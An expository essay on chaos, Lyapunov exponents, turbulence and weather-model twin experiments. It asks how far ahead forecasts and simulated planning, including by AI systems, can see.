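# Chaos, Predictability Horizons and the Limits of Planning by Simulation

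## What a predictability horizon is and why planners want simulated feedback

A predictability horizon is the lead time after which a forecast does no better than one based on past averages alone. A good weather forecast for tomorrow is informative, but a forecast of rain on a particular day next spring is about as useful as knowing what spring is usually like. Meteorologists have argued about these horizons since the late 1950s, and ecologists and electrical engineers have since applied the idea to their own forecasts. The mathematics of chaos explains why some systems have such horizons. Predictability horizons also matter to anyone who uses a simulation to choose between plans, because simulating a plan means forecasting its results.

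### Late results and simulated ones

Some work can be judged as soon as it is finished. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, an essay on how much AI systems would gain from long-term strategy, give software, bridge designs and scientific papers as examples. They contrast these with the strategies of company and national leaders, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. The planner of a school reform with a twenty-year payoff gets one result, after twenty years, and none for the reforms rejected in its favor.

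Planners also learn very little from a single result. A bare verdict of success or failure holds at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, however long the effort behind it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* applies this limit to reinforcement learning, which trains language models by rewarding attempts that succeed. Once an attempt runs past 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), the training yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. A twenty-year reform judged only as a success or failure yields even less information for the effort involved.

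Simulated feedback avoids both difficulties. The planner builds a model of the system, runs a plan in it from start to finish (one such run is a rollout), scores the result, and then repeats this for a rival plan. Simulating twenty years may take a few seconds, and the planner also gets scores for the rejected plans. Barak and Edelman doubt that very elaborate long-range strategies are worthwhile, but still think it plausible that leaders could use AI to simulate the effects of their decisions.

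Such a score needs a starting state, rules for stepping that state forward, and a measure of the outcome. The starting state is a value for every variable in the model. A pendulum has two variables, its angle and angular velocity, while a working weather model of the early 2000s had more than 10 million (Smith, 2003, *Predictability and Chaos*). The rules turn the state at one moment into the state at the next, taking into account the plan, which is a list of the planner's actions on the system over time. The measure turns the simulated history into a number, such as tonnes of wheat or years of schooling.

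The planner can choose the measure, but the starting state and the rules have to match the world, and that is much of the difficulty. In one way a planner needs less than a forecaster, because choosing between plan A and plan B only requires ranking them correctly. An error that shifts both scores by the same amount does no harm. This helps only while the two runs share their errors, and in a chaotic system they stop doing so fairly soon.

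### How a small error grows

In a system with sensitive dependence, tiny differences between two starting states grow into large differences later. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist, made this property famous in the 1960s with small models of moving air. Even a system that follows exact rules, with no chance in them, can have it.

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, puts a number on this. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby states move apart, so a gap that starts at size δ₀ has grown to roughly δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. If λ is positive and the system stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a long review of the mathematics, go from there to a horizon in one step. Suppose the forecaster can put up with an error of size Δ. The forecast stays usable until δ₀e^(λT) = Δ, and solving for T gives

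T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here T is the horizon, δ₀ is the error in the starting state, Δ is the largest tolerable error, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If errors in a system double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. With a starting error of 1% of the tolerable one, Δ/δ₀ is 100 and the horizon is ln(100)/ln 2, or about 6.6 days. If better instruments cut the starting error tenfold, to 0.1% of the tolerable one, the horizon extends to about 10 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 3.3 days. Forecasting a full month ahead would require a starting error about a billion times smaller than the tolerable one. Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the general point in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that smaller starting errors bring "only … logarithmic returns" in forecast length.

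The exponent affects the predictability horizon far more than the quality of the instruments does. Lorenz once gave an example with slower growth, reprinted in *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023), in which a temperature reading is off by 1 °C and the error doubles every four days. The error is 4 °C after eight days, which most users would tolerate, and 32 °C after twenty days, which none would. With that doubling time, a tenfold better thermometer would extend the forecast by about 13 days, instead of the 3.3 days it would add if errors doubled daily. Errors in the real atmosphere grow faster than in Lorenz's example. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) puts the atmosphere's largest exponent at about 0.35 to 0.5 per day, so the fastest-growing errors double in roughly a day and a half to two days.

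The formula assumes that errors grow exponentially until they reach Δ, and Boffetta and colleagues require that Δ be "not too large". In turbulent fluids, errors grow exponentially only at first and then follow a slower, algebraic law, as *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) describes.

Smith has a more basic objection: λ is an average over infinite time, whereas a forecast covers a finite period. If a system's errors hold steady half the time and grow fourfold the other half, its exponent is the same as if they doubled at every step, but the system is sometimes easy to forecast. In Smith's more extreme case, errors halve nine times out of ten and grow about half a million times on the tenth, and the exponent is still the same. Smith concludes that the moment when a forecast becomes useless is "unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent". This strong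 claim counts against reading a horizon in days directly from λ. While errors are small, the formula is still a fair guide to how slowly the horizon lengthens as measurements improve, but finding the actual number of days requires comparing forecasts with what happened.

### The forecast to beat

That comparison needs a baseline, usually climatology, which is the long-run statistics of the system. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, identified weather with the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant and climate with the statistics of many such states. A climatological forecast for 5 March does not use today's weather map. It gives the average, or the whole spread, of the weather in early March of past years.

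The climatological average is harder to beat than it sounds. Far enough ahead, a single simulated forecast and the real weather are two unrelated draws from the same climate. Both vary around the average, so the forecast's mean squared error rises to twice the climatological variance, as Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) point out in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*. Forecasting the average gives an error equal to that variance. A single detailed run therefore becomes worse than the average well before it has lost all its information about the weather.

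Forecasters learn more from a model by running it many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of this ensemble of runs gives an estimate of how likely each outcome is. Smith gives the example of the storm that struck France on 26 December 1999. Forty-two hours ahead, the European forecasting centre's two best-guess runs looked rather different from the weather that came, but about a fifth of the 50 ensemble members contained storms. Smith admits that nobody knew how to turn that fraction into a trustworthy probability, but the ensemble still gave a good deal more warning than the best-guess runs.

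Buizza and Leutbecher define the horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble stops being more skilful than the climatological distribution. They score the whole forecast distribution against the observed value and require the ensemble's advantage to be statistically significant over many forecasts. The horizon is longer for averages over large areas or long periods than for the weather at one place and moment.

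Other definitions are in use. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) separates a limit relative to climatology from one based on a tolerable error that the user chooses, like Δ in the formula. One forecast can have several limits of the second kind, because an error of 2 °C may be acceptable to most people but make the forecast useless to a farmer with a crop at risk. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) instead proposes the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast's error. This limit depends on the best starting state anyone could find, possibly with hindsight, so it can lie far beyond the lead time at which real forecasts stop being useful.

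The practical horizon is how far ahead forecasters can predict with today's measurements and models, while the intrinsic horizon is how far ahead they could predict if both were nearly perfect. For day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the practical horizon at around 10 days. The traditional figure for the intrinsic horizon is about two weeks. Craig and Selz (2025), in *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts*, summarise numerical experiments suggesting that medium-range forecasts have on average not yet reached the intrinsic horizon.

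A forecast record reveals only the practical horizon, because a bad forecast may just reflect a bad model. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026) makes the same distinction for electricity grid measurements, separating accuracy, which depends on both the model and the data, from intrinsic predictability, which is a property of the data. To estimate the intrinsic horizon, researchers usually have to let a model forecast its own output, so the estimate is only as good as the model.

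The formula alone sets no intrinsic horizon, since T grows without limit as δ₀ shrinks towards zero. A hard limit exists only if no instrument can reduce the starting error below some minimum, or if small-scale errors spread to large scales so fast that shrinking them further adds almost nothing to T. The second possibility is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, which sensitive dependence alone does not imply.

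Some of a simulator's output may still be useful past the horizon. Heninger and Johnson note that for relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics stay predictable after the particular course of events no longer is. A simulator might then show that a higher sea wall means fewer floods per century, even though it cannot predict when any one flood will happen. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even statistical predictions fail.

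### Four ways a forecast can fail

Chaos is only one reason for missing the future. At least four things can go wrong, and they call for different remedies.

A forecast may fail because the forecaster does not know the starting state. The horizon formula describes this failure. Better instruments help slowly, but in a chaotic system they can never remove the uncertainty completely. Smith cites a proof that some uncertainty about the present remains even with a perfect model and an infinitely long record of imperfect past observations.

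A forecast can fail because the model's rules are wrong, which Smith calls model inadequacy. Limited resolution is a simple case. A weather model with grid cells tens of kilometres wide describes many different real atmospheres identically, although they have different futures, and no setting of its variables can be the true one. Running an ensemble of starting states does not solve this, since every run uses the same faulty rules. One test for telling wrong rules from a wrong starting state is to search for a run of the model that matches past observations to within their margin of error. If no such run exists over the period of interest, a better starting state cannot fix the forecast. Smith knows of no systematic way to correct an inadequate model and writes that progress "requires having a good idea."

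The system may be truly random, or subject to outside disturbances that are random for practical purposes. Unlike measurement error, which affects only what we observe, this noise changes the system's path. Heninger and Johnson list thermal noise and quantum effects among its sources, and in a chaotic system such disturbances can grow until they matter at everyday scales. Even a simulation that started with no error would therefore develop one. The best a simulator can do is run many times, each time drawing random noise with the right statistics.

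Finally, people may react to the forecast. Boffetta and colleagues set this case aside in a footnote by assuming an observer outside the system, but social forecasters often can't make that assumption. Depositors who hear a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and make it fail, while drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may avoid it and leave it empty. Measuring the bank or the road beforehand isn't enough to predict the outcome, because the forecast is one of its causes. Planners meet this problem constantly, since competitors and voters can read a plan and respond to it. A simulator could in principle include those responses, but its rules would then have to model how people read forecasts.

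### Why simulated games work

Chess and Go avoid nearly all of these problems. Both players can see the complete state of the game on the board, and chance plays no part. The rules are short, and a programmer can copy them without error, including the rule for who has won, so a simulated game works exactly like a real one. The opponent reacts, but only with legal moves, and a program can list them all.

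Simulation stays accurate in games even though they are sensitive to small changes. Shifting one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. But the initial error δ₀ is exactly zero and the rules add no error later, so the formula gives no predictability horizon. A program can play a game through to the end, hundreds of moves later, and draw sound conclusions about its opening.

Mind Matters (2021), quoting a 2018 article in *Quanta Magazine*, reports that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The same piece quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos: "Games are a very, very unusual thing".

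Barak and Edelman build their case on this difference, arguing that real-world unpredictability makes strategies based on long trees of moves and counter-moves far less useful than they are in chess. The direction of the effect seems right, given what errors in the state and the rules do to a simulation, but its size is less clear. They illustrate it with a sketched curve in which foresight flattens out at some finite horizon, and they give no figure for where that horizon lies in business or politics.

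## What the mathematics of chaos does and does not prove

No theorem establishes how far ahead business or politics can be predicted. Even for the weather, where physicists know the governing equations, mathematics alone is not enough to calculate the limit in days.

The work on weather began with an accident around 1960, when Lorenz wanted a second look at part of a run of his twelve-variable weather model. (Lean Logic's *Butterfly Effect, The* dates this to 1959, James Gleick's history of chaos to 1961.) He typed in a row of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the model from there. The new run should have repeated the old one, but the gap between them doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month the two runs bore no resemblance to each other. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so Lorenz had typed 0.506 where the model had used 0.506127.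 An error of that size, about one part in 4,000, grows as large as the quantity itself after twelve doublings, which take 48 days at four days each.

### Three equations

Lorenz then looked for a much smaller system with the same behaviour, and in 1963 published one with three variables. It is a crude description of a layer of fluid, warm below and cool above, that turns over in rolls:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

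dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the speed of the overturning, with its sign giving the direction, and y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid. The variable z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constants σ and β depend on the fluid and the shape of the rolls, while ρ measures the strength of the heating. Lorenz used σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28. With those values the fluid rolls one way for an irregular number of swings, then reverses, and the motion never repeats itself.

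The unpredictability comes from the products xz and xy. They represent advection, the carrying of heat by the fluid's own motion. Lorenz (1975) thought advection was also the most important cause of unpredictability in the atmosphere.

Part of the case for instability can be made without a computer. A system that stays within bounds must eventually return very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, the system would then keep repeating its earlier history almost exactly. So in a bounded system that never settles into repetition, small differences must grow. The weather has daily and yearly cycles but does not otherwise repeat, and Lorenz (1982) took this as sufficient evidence that the atmosphere is unstable. He added that this does not show how long the uncertainty takes to become large. The evidence that Lorenz's three equations are chaotic came from computer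 runs until 1999, when Warwick Tucker proved that they are.

None of this puts a limit on forecasting. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that in the 1963 system the later state depends continuously on the starting state: as the starting error shrinks to zero, so does the error at any chosen later time. The horizon formula therefore applies. With a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9 per unit of model time, each extra correct decimal place in the starting state lengthens the forecast by about 2.5 units, or three to four swings of the fluid. According to Physics in Action's *Why do weather forecasts go wrong?*, better measurements can also extend forecasts of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) without limit.

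As Smith objected, such an average hides large differences between starting states. Palmer follows a small ring of possible starting states through Lorenz's 1963 equations. From one place the ring does not grow at all, while from another it stretches into the shape of a banana and then a boomerang. When the ring starts almost midway between the states where the fluid rolls one way and those where it rolls the other, the forecaster soon cannot tell which way the fluid will turn.

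### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In practice, nobody can add decimal places forever. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how soon they run out for a ball bouncing between the three round disks at the top of a pinball table. The calculation assumes a flat, frictionless table and bounces that lose no energy, so the ball moves at constant speed.

Suppose two possible paths for the ball are parallel and a tiny distance db apart. They strike a disk of radius R at slightly different points, where the directions the surface faces differ by a small angle dθ. The geometry of the circle gives db = R cos θ dθ, where θ is the angle at which the ball meets the surface, measured from the perpendicular. Because a ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrives, the two paths diverge after the bounce by 2dθ. The next disk is at least L away, so the paths are at least 2L dθ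 apart when they reach it. Since cos θ is never more than 1, that distance is at least (2L/R) db.

Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path can hit a disk in the middle while the other misses it.

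The horizon formula gives the same answer if λ is ln 5 per bounce. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three bounces, and one a million times more accurate allows fewer than nine more.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The growth rate used for errors is sound, but it is a minimum, so the real limit may be lower. The atom-width limit on precision is more doubtful. Heninger bases it on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, but this effect is weaker for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it starts to matter only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. A starting error of that size would allow about 22 bounces to be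 predicted, though vibrating atoms in the disks and stray air molecules would probably ruin the forecast well before then. The number of predictable bounces is still limited and small, but no law of physics sets it at 12.

### Errors that climb from small eddies to large ones

The pinball's horizon depends on the smallest possible starting error. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids show the butterfly effect in the strict sense. However small the starting error between two states of such a fluid, they become as different within a fixed time as two states picked at random.

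The 1963 equations cannot produce this behaviour because they do not describe how motions of different sizes affect each other. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz explained that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in eddies smaller than the clouds double faster still. Even a forecast that starts with perfect knowledge of the large pattern therefore does not stay accurate for long, because errors in the small eddies spread to the clouds and then to the whole system.

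Palmer illustrates the consequence with a forecast model that is good for seven days. Its only fault is that it cannot represent anything smaller than its grid boxes. A bigger computer allows boxes half the size. If errors grow twice as fast each time the smallest scale is halved, the first halving adds only 3.5 days to the forecast, the next adds 1.75 days, and so on. An infinite number of halvings gives 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

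Palmer chose the factor of one half to keep the arithmetic simple. The theory of turbulence gives a better one, by steps that *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) sets out. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies and small for large ones, and let E(k) be the energy spectrum, meaning the energy of the motion per unit of wavenumber. Eddies of size 1/k have a typical speed u of about √(kE(k)) and need a time of about 1/(ku) to turn over once. Lorenz assumed that an error needs roughly one turnover time to spread from eddies of half that size. The delay at each scale is then

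τ(k) ∝ k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence E(k) falls off as k^(−5/3), so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the eddy size doubles k and multiplies the delay by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If τ₀ is the delay at the largest scale, the total time for an error to climb from infinitely small eddies to the largest is

T = τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ₀

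If the largest eddies are 1,000 km across and τ₀ is five days, the sum is 13.5 days. The five largest scales account for 90% of it. Scales of 1 km and below contribute about 1%, so a perfect record of all motion smaller than a kilometre would extend the forecast by only about three hours. The Lyapunov exponent does not affect this total, because it describes how fast the tiniest errors grow in the fastest eddies, and those errors stop growing almost at once.

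The result depends heavily on the spectrum. If E(k) falls off as k^(−3), as it does in idealised two-dimensional turbulence, the two powers of k in the formula cancel and the delay is the same at every scale. Each halving then adds another τ₀, so the sum grows without limit and better measurements keep extending the forecast. *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* relates the difference to the energy in the small eddies, with errors reaching the large scales faster when those eddies have more energy.

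Aircraft measurements show that the atmosphere has both spectra, close to k^(−3) for motions from a few thousand kilometres down to roughly 500 km and close to k^(−5/3) for smaller ones. The theory therefore still gives a finite horizon, but a longer one than the k^(−5/3) spectrum alone would give. If the scales of 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 km each add one full delay and the series of shrinking delays starts at 500 km, the total is about 5.7 delays instead of 2.7.

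### What remains unproved

Lorenz presented the 1969 result as a proposal and tested it in a simplified model. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) reviewed what later work had added. In 2014 it was an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a predictability horizon that no reduction in error can extend. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew, and connected the question with the Millennium Prize problem of whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

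Palmer, Döring and Seregin did find evidence for a weaker version, from simplified atmospheric models and from operational forecasts. This version applies to starting errors that are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the scales at which viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) smooths out the motion. In air those scales are around a millimetre. Below them there are no smaller and faster eddies, so ordinary exponential error growth takes over. A forecaster who could measure the whole atmosphere to a fraction of a millimetre could then lengthen the forecast again with each further improvement in precision. But the smallest eddies turn over in about a second, so a tenfold improvement would add only seconds. For planning, this hardly differs from an absolute horizon.

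The weaker version is also intermittent, according to Palmer, Döring and Seregin, who say that ensembles can give warning of it.

Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, a letter replying to Palmer, also appeal to viscosity, arguing that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because molecular friction damps out so small a motion. They may well be right about the butterfly, but Lorenz's 1969 argument works just as well with errors a kilometre across, and every real forecast starts with many errors of that size. The term "butterfly effect" became popular through Gleick's 1987 book, and its usual meaning is not the one Lorenz had in mind, as Backreaction's *The Real Butterfly Effect* (2020) recounts.

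Errors in the large weather pattern may limit forecasts more than errors in small eddies do. Durran and Gingrich (2014) modified Lorenz's model and found that, with a k^(−5/3) spectrum, the loss of predictability depends on the absolute size of the starting error and hardly at all on its spatial scale. Motions 1,000 km across have about 100 times the energy of motions 1 km across, so an error of 1% in the energy of the large motions reduces predictability about as much as knowing nothing about the small ones. In simulations of two winter storms, they found the largest starting errors at the longest wavelengths, and they concluded that errors in the large pattern may often limit regional forecasts. If so, observing the large pattern better could still improve forecasts, even though resolving ever smaller eddies would not.

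There are also doubts about whether Lorenz's model suits the atmosphere. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that the model combines equations for two-dimensional flow with a k^(−5/3) spectrum at the scale of weather systems, where both theory and observation favour k^(−3). *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that interactions among many eddies can make large-scale motion in two-dimensional flow more predictable. This does not refute Lorenz, because the atmosphere is only approximately two-dimensional, and only at large scales, but it does confirm that predictability depends on the kind of flow.

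*Chaotic Hamiltonian dynamics of surface air temperature* (2018) calls predictability "smooth" if better measurements can extend it indefinitely and "rough" if they cannot. Researchers had generally assumed that the predictability of weather was rough. The paper argues that it is smooth for surface air temperature, at least over the periods it examines. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the shape of a spectrum.

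The meteorologist Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues accept the 1969 model as an illustration of chaos but think it unsuitable for estimating the real atmosphere's intrinsic horizon. The model lacks baroclinic processes, through which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, and it has no dissipation, the loss of that energy to friction. Shen and colleagues say that Lorenz acknowledged the problem in 1996.

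*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, although many people credit it to the 1969 model, which gave a limit of slightly over two weeks. The report relied on an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows only sevenfold in two weeks, so the figure depended on the size of the starting errors and required no argument about infinitely small eddies. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes a later recollection of the report, according to which "there is no reason that it is a fixed number" and the horizon should vary with region, season, height and the scale of the weather.

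The history does not show that two weeks is wrong, only that the figure came from models and not from a theorem.

### A ceiling of 129 days

In 2026 Wei Zhang, Zoltan Toth and colleagues published a much higher figure in *A New Approach to Estimating the Limit of Predictability* (*Advances in Atmospheric Sciences*). In Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*, Toth objects to earlier work because nobody can observe or simulate the very smallest errors, so every estimate depends on an assumption about how they behave. The new method uses energy to avoid that assumption.

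The argument starts with a sealed atmosphere that follows exact rules from a perfectly known state. It would keep all the information about that state, and a perfect model could forecast it forever. The real atmosphere absorbs sunlight, whose photons have random and unknowable phases (the timing of their waves). Sunlight therefore adds noise, first at the smallest scales and then, through the motion of the air, at larger ones. Zhang, Toth and colleagues hold that the atmosphere retains no information about its starting state once incoming energy has replaced all the energy it had at the start, which they estimate takes 129 days, give or take seven.

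A rough calculation gives a similar result. The air above one square metre of ground has a mass of about ten tonnes and holds roughly 2.5 billion joules, mostly as heat. The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates heat away at about 240 watts per square metre on average. Replacing all of that energy at this rate would take about 120 days.

Toth told Physics World that skilful forecasts might extend from 14 days to 129. But according to the paper's summary, the useful range could grow by at most 57 days, to about 71, as Adrien (2026) correctly reports in *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours*. From then until day 129, forecasts would have still weaker skill.

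This ceiling can be so far above two weeks because it leaves out most of what ruins real forecasts. It assumes a perfect model and no starting error. It also ignores how fast chaos amplifies the noise once sunlight has brought it in, which is a serious gap. Heninger's pinball neither gains nor loses energy, yet a disturbance the width of an atom makes its path unpredictable within a dozen bounces. In Lorenz's 1969 argument, noise in the smallest eddies reaches the largest after a few turnover times, long before sunlight has replaced the atmosphere's energy. Toth says that the equivalence between energy turnover and the limit of predictability came to the team "intuitively", but the argument needs more than intuition at that point. An upper bound of 129 days is compatible with an intrinsic horizon of two, three or ten weeks, and it gives little reason to expect one near the top of that range.

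### Predicting the state and predicting the statistics

All these horizons apply to predicting a system's state from its starting point, which Lorenz called predictability of the first kind. His "predictability of the second kind" means predicting a system's statistics from outside conditions, such as the strength of sunlight, and this can remain possible beyond those horizons. In January, a forecaster in Paris cannot say whether 10 July will be wet, but can say with great confidence that July will be warmer than January, because that is determined by the angle of the sun rather than by today's weather.

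The 1963 equations illustrate the difference. According to lecture notes from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, steady rolling becomes unstable once the heating ρ rises past about 24.7, with Lorenz's other constants unchanged. If ρ is reduced from 28 to 20, the irregular switching eventually gives way to steady rolling from almost any starting point. Anyone who knows ρ can predict this without measuring x, y or z. But a minute difference at the start can still determine which way the fluid ends up rolling.

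Suppose a planner wants to reduce the switching. Lowering ρ to 20 will work, and a simulator can show this even for times far beyond the horizon for the state. A single push to x at ρ = 28 changes every later switch but leaves the long-run statistics exactly the same, so it does not reduce switching on average. Past the horizon, a simulator with any realistic starting error cannot predict which way the fluid will be rolling at a given moment, with or without the push.

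Getting the statistics right still takes a good model. Palmer reports that adding a little random noise to the 1963 equations makes the fluid keep to each direction of rolling for longer. This counterintuitive effect occurs because the switches happen in small regions of the system's range of states, where slight noise can disrupt them. A simulator without the noise would therefore predict too many switches, even with the exact value of ρ. Palmer sees a similar fault in many climate models, which use fixed formulas for clouds and other processes too small for their grids. He argues that no consistent fixed formula for those processes exists, and that leaving out the randomness contributes to the models' long-term errors.

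## Twin weather simulations and the record of real forecasts

A twin experiment runs the same weather model twice, changing only the starting state by a small amount. The experimenter treats one run as the real weather and the other as a forecast of it, so the gap between them represents forecast error. The gap grows until the two simulated weather maps are no more alike than maps from two different years. It then stops growing, and meteorologists say the error has saturated. The time to saturation is an estimate of the intrinsic horizon, because the forecast run has a nearly perfect starting state and uses the same model that produced the simulated weather, which makes its model perfect.

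Nobody can restart the real atmosphere with one temperature changed, so only a simulation allows this test.

### From a borrowed computer to a 3 km grid

In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, the climate modeller Warren Washington recalls the first such run with the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early simulation of the global atmosphere. He and a programmer worked through a Saturday night on the UCLA Medical School's idle IBM 7090 computer, rerunning the model with a small wave added to its temperatures. After three or four weeks, the storms in both hemispheres were entirely different from those in the undisturbed run, but the average climate was the same.

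Washington showed the results to Charney, whose panel published the two-week limit in 1966. The panel reached that limit by extrapolating from the doubling time, although its experiments had given longer times. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes the panel's report that the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability after 19 days when the disturbance was random, 26 days when it was a wave and 29 days when it was localised. Joseph Smagorinsky, whose model the panel also used, later put the limit at three weeks or more.

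The grids of the 1960s were far too coarse to represent individual storm clouds, where errors grow fastest. In 2018 Judt, in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, ran a global model on a 4 km grid, fine enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. Judt ran three pairs of twins, for 10, 15 and 20 days. The disturbance was random noise of about a hundredth of a degree in the temperature at every point. Only the 20-day pair reached saturation, on day 17. Because this was a single case, Judt put the limit at "around 2–3 weeks" rather than at exactly 17 days.

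Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the remaining gap better measurements could close. They took the 9 km model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used for its daily forecasts and ran it for 20 days from six starting dates, three in winter and three in summer. From each date they made ten runs whose starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty, and ten more with differences a tenth as large. The errors saturated after 10 to 12 days in the first set and after 14 to 15 days in the second.

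One of their cases was a cold surge that left much of northern Europe more than 5 °C below normal on 8 January 2016. The undisturbed forecast, made fifteen days ahead, missed it. The ten runs with the reduced differences gave forecasts that differed drastically from one another. One had slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where the real temperatures were normal or a little above. A planner who took that tiny disturbance for the effect of some action would have concluded that the action had changed the weather on two continents.

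Zhang and colleagues also ran one pair of twins for ten days in an American model with a 3 km grid, and the errors grew at about the same rate as in the European model.

In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) tested how forecasts improve as errors in the starting state shrink from today's size to almost none. They chose 12 dates between October 2016 and September 2017 and scaled ECMWF's uncertainty for each to 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of its real size. They ran five 31-day simulations for each combination of date and scale. Their 40 km grid was too coarse to simulate storm clouds directly, so they added a random element to the formulas for these clouds to imitate the errors the clouds would produce. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1% extended the forecast by four to five days, and nearly all of that gain came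 from the reduction to 10%.

### From storm clouds to planetary waves

Errors grow at varying rates before they saturate. Zhang, Bei and colleagues described three stages of this growth in *A multistage error-growth conceptual model for mesoscale predictability*, and later experiments with other models broadly confirm them.

The error starts in storm clouds. A slightly warmer or moister patch of air can determine whether a cloud becomes a thunderstorm. Water condensing in the rising air releases heat, which makes the air rise faster, so a small difference between the twins grows quickly. Within about an hour, the individual storm clouds in the two runs no longer match. Selz and Craig (2015), in *Upscale Error Growth in a High-Resolution Simulation of a Summertime Weather Event*, simulated four summer days over Europe and found that errors at this stage grew by a factor of 2.7 every half hour.

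This growth soon stops, because the clouds in the two simulations come to differ as much as clouds can. Over roughly the next day, the differences spread to the surrounding air. Air that rises in a thunderstorm flows outwards near the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where nearly all weather occurs. Because the two simulations have storms in different places, the outflow also pushes on the jet stream in different places. The Earth's rotation then brings wind and pressure back into balance, leaving small differences in the large-scale flow that no longer depend on the original storms.

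From about the second day, these differences grow along with the ordinary highs and lows of the middle latitudes. They end up in the planetary waves, the meanders of the jet stream thousands of kilometres long. In Judt's longest pair of twin simulations, this stage lasted until day 13, and the differences doubled every day and a half to two days for most of it.

The stages follow this order on average, but Schmidt, Riemer and Selz (2023) tracked individual patches of error through a simulation and found that some went through the stages repeatedly. Judt's results also differ from Lorenz's account, in which errors spread from small eddies to large ones, because errors in the 4 km runs grew at all scales at once.

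### Why gains shrink below a tenth of today's error

The horizon formula from the theory of chaos promises the same extra time for every tenfold cut in the starting error. The twins show something less generous, and Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with an equation that explains why:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a fraction of its saturated value, so it runs from 0 to 1. The constant a is the growth rate of errors in the large weather systems, and b is the rate at which storm clouds and other small-scale processes feed new error into them. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as ε rises and stops it when ε reaches 1.

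While ε is still small that last factor is close to 1, and the equation has a simple solution. If the error starts at ε₀, then after a time t it is

ε(t) = (ε₀ + b/a)e^(at) − b/a

The forecast therefore behaves as if its starting error were ε₀ + b/a, even when ε₀ is zero. As long as ε₀ is much larger than b/a, better measurements lengthen the forecast in line with the horizon formula. Once ε₀ is smaller than b/a, they add little. Suppose b/a is a hundredth of today's starting error energy. Energy is proportional to the square of the error's size, so cutting every starting error to a tenth cuts the energy to a hundredth. That gives 85% of the extra forecast time that a perfect starting state would give.

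Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's starting errors by 20% would add about a day to the forecast, halving them would add about two days, and cutting them tenfold would add three to five. They used the fitted equation to estimate the effect of reducing the errors much further, and found that this would extend the forecast by only hours or minutes more at most.

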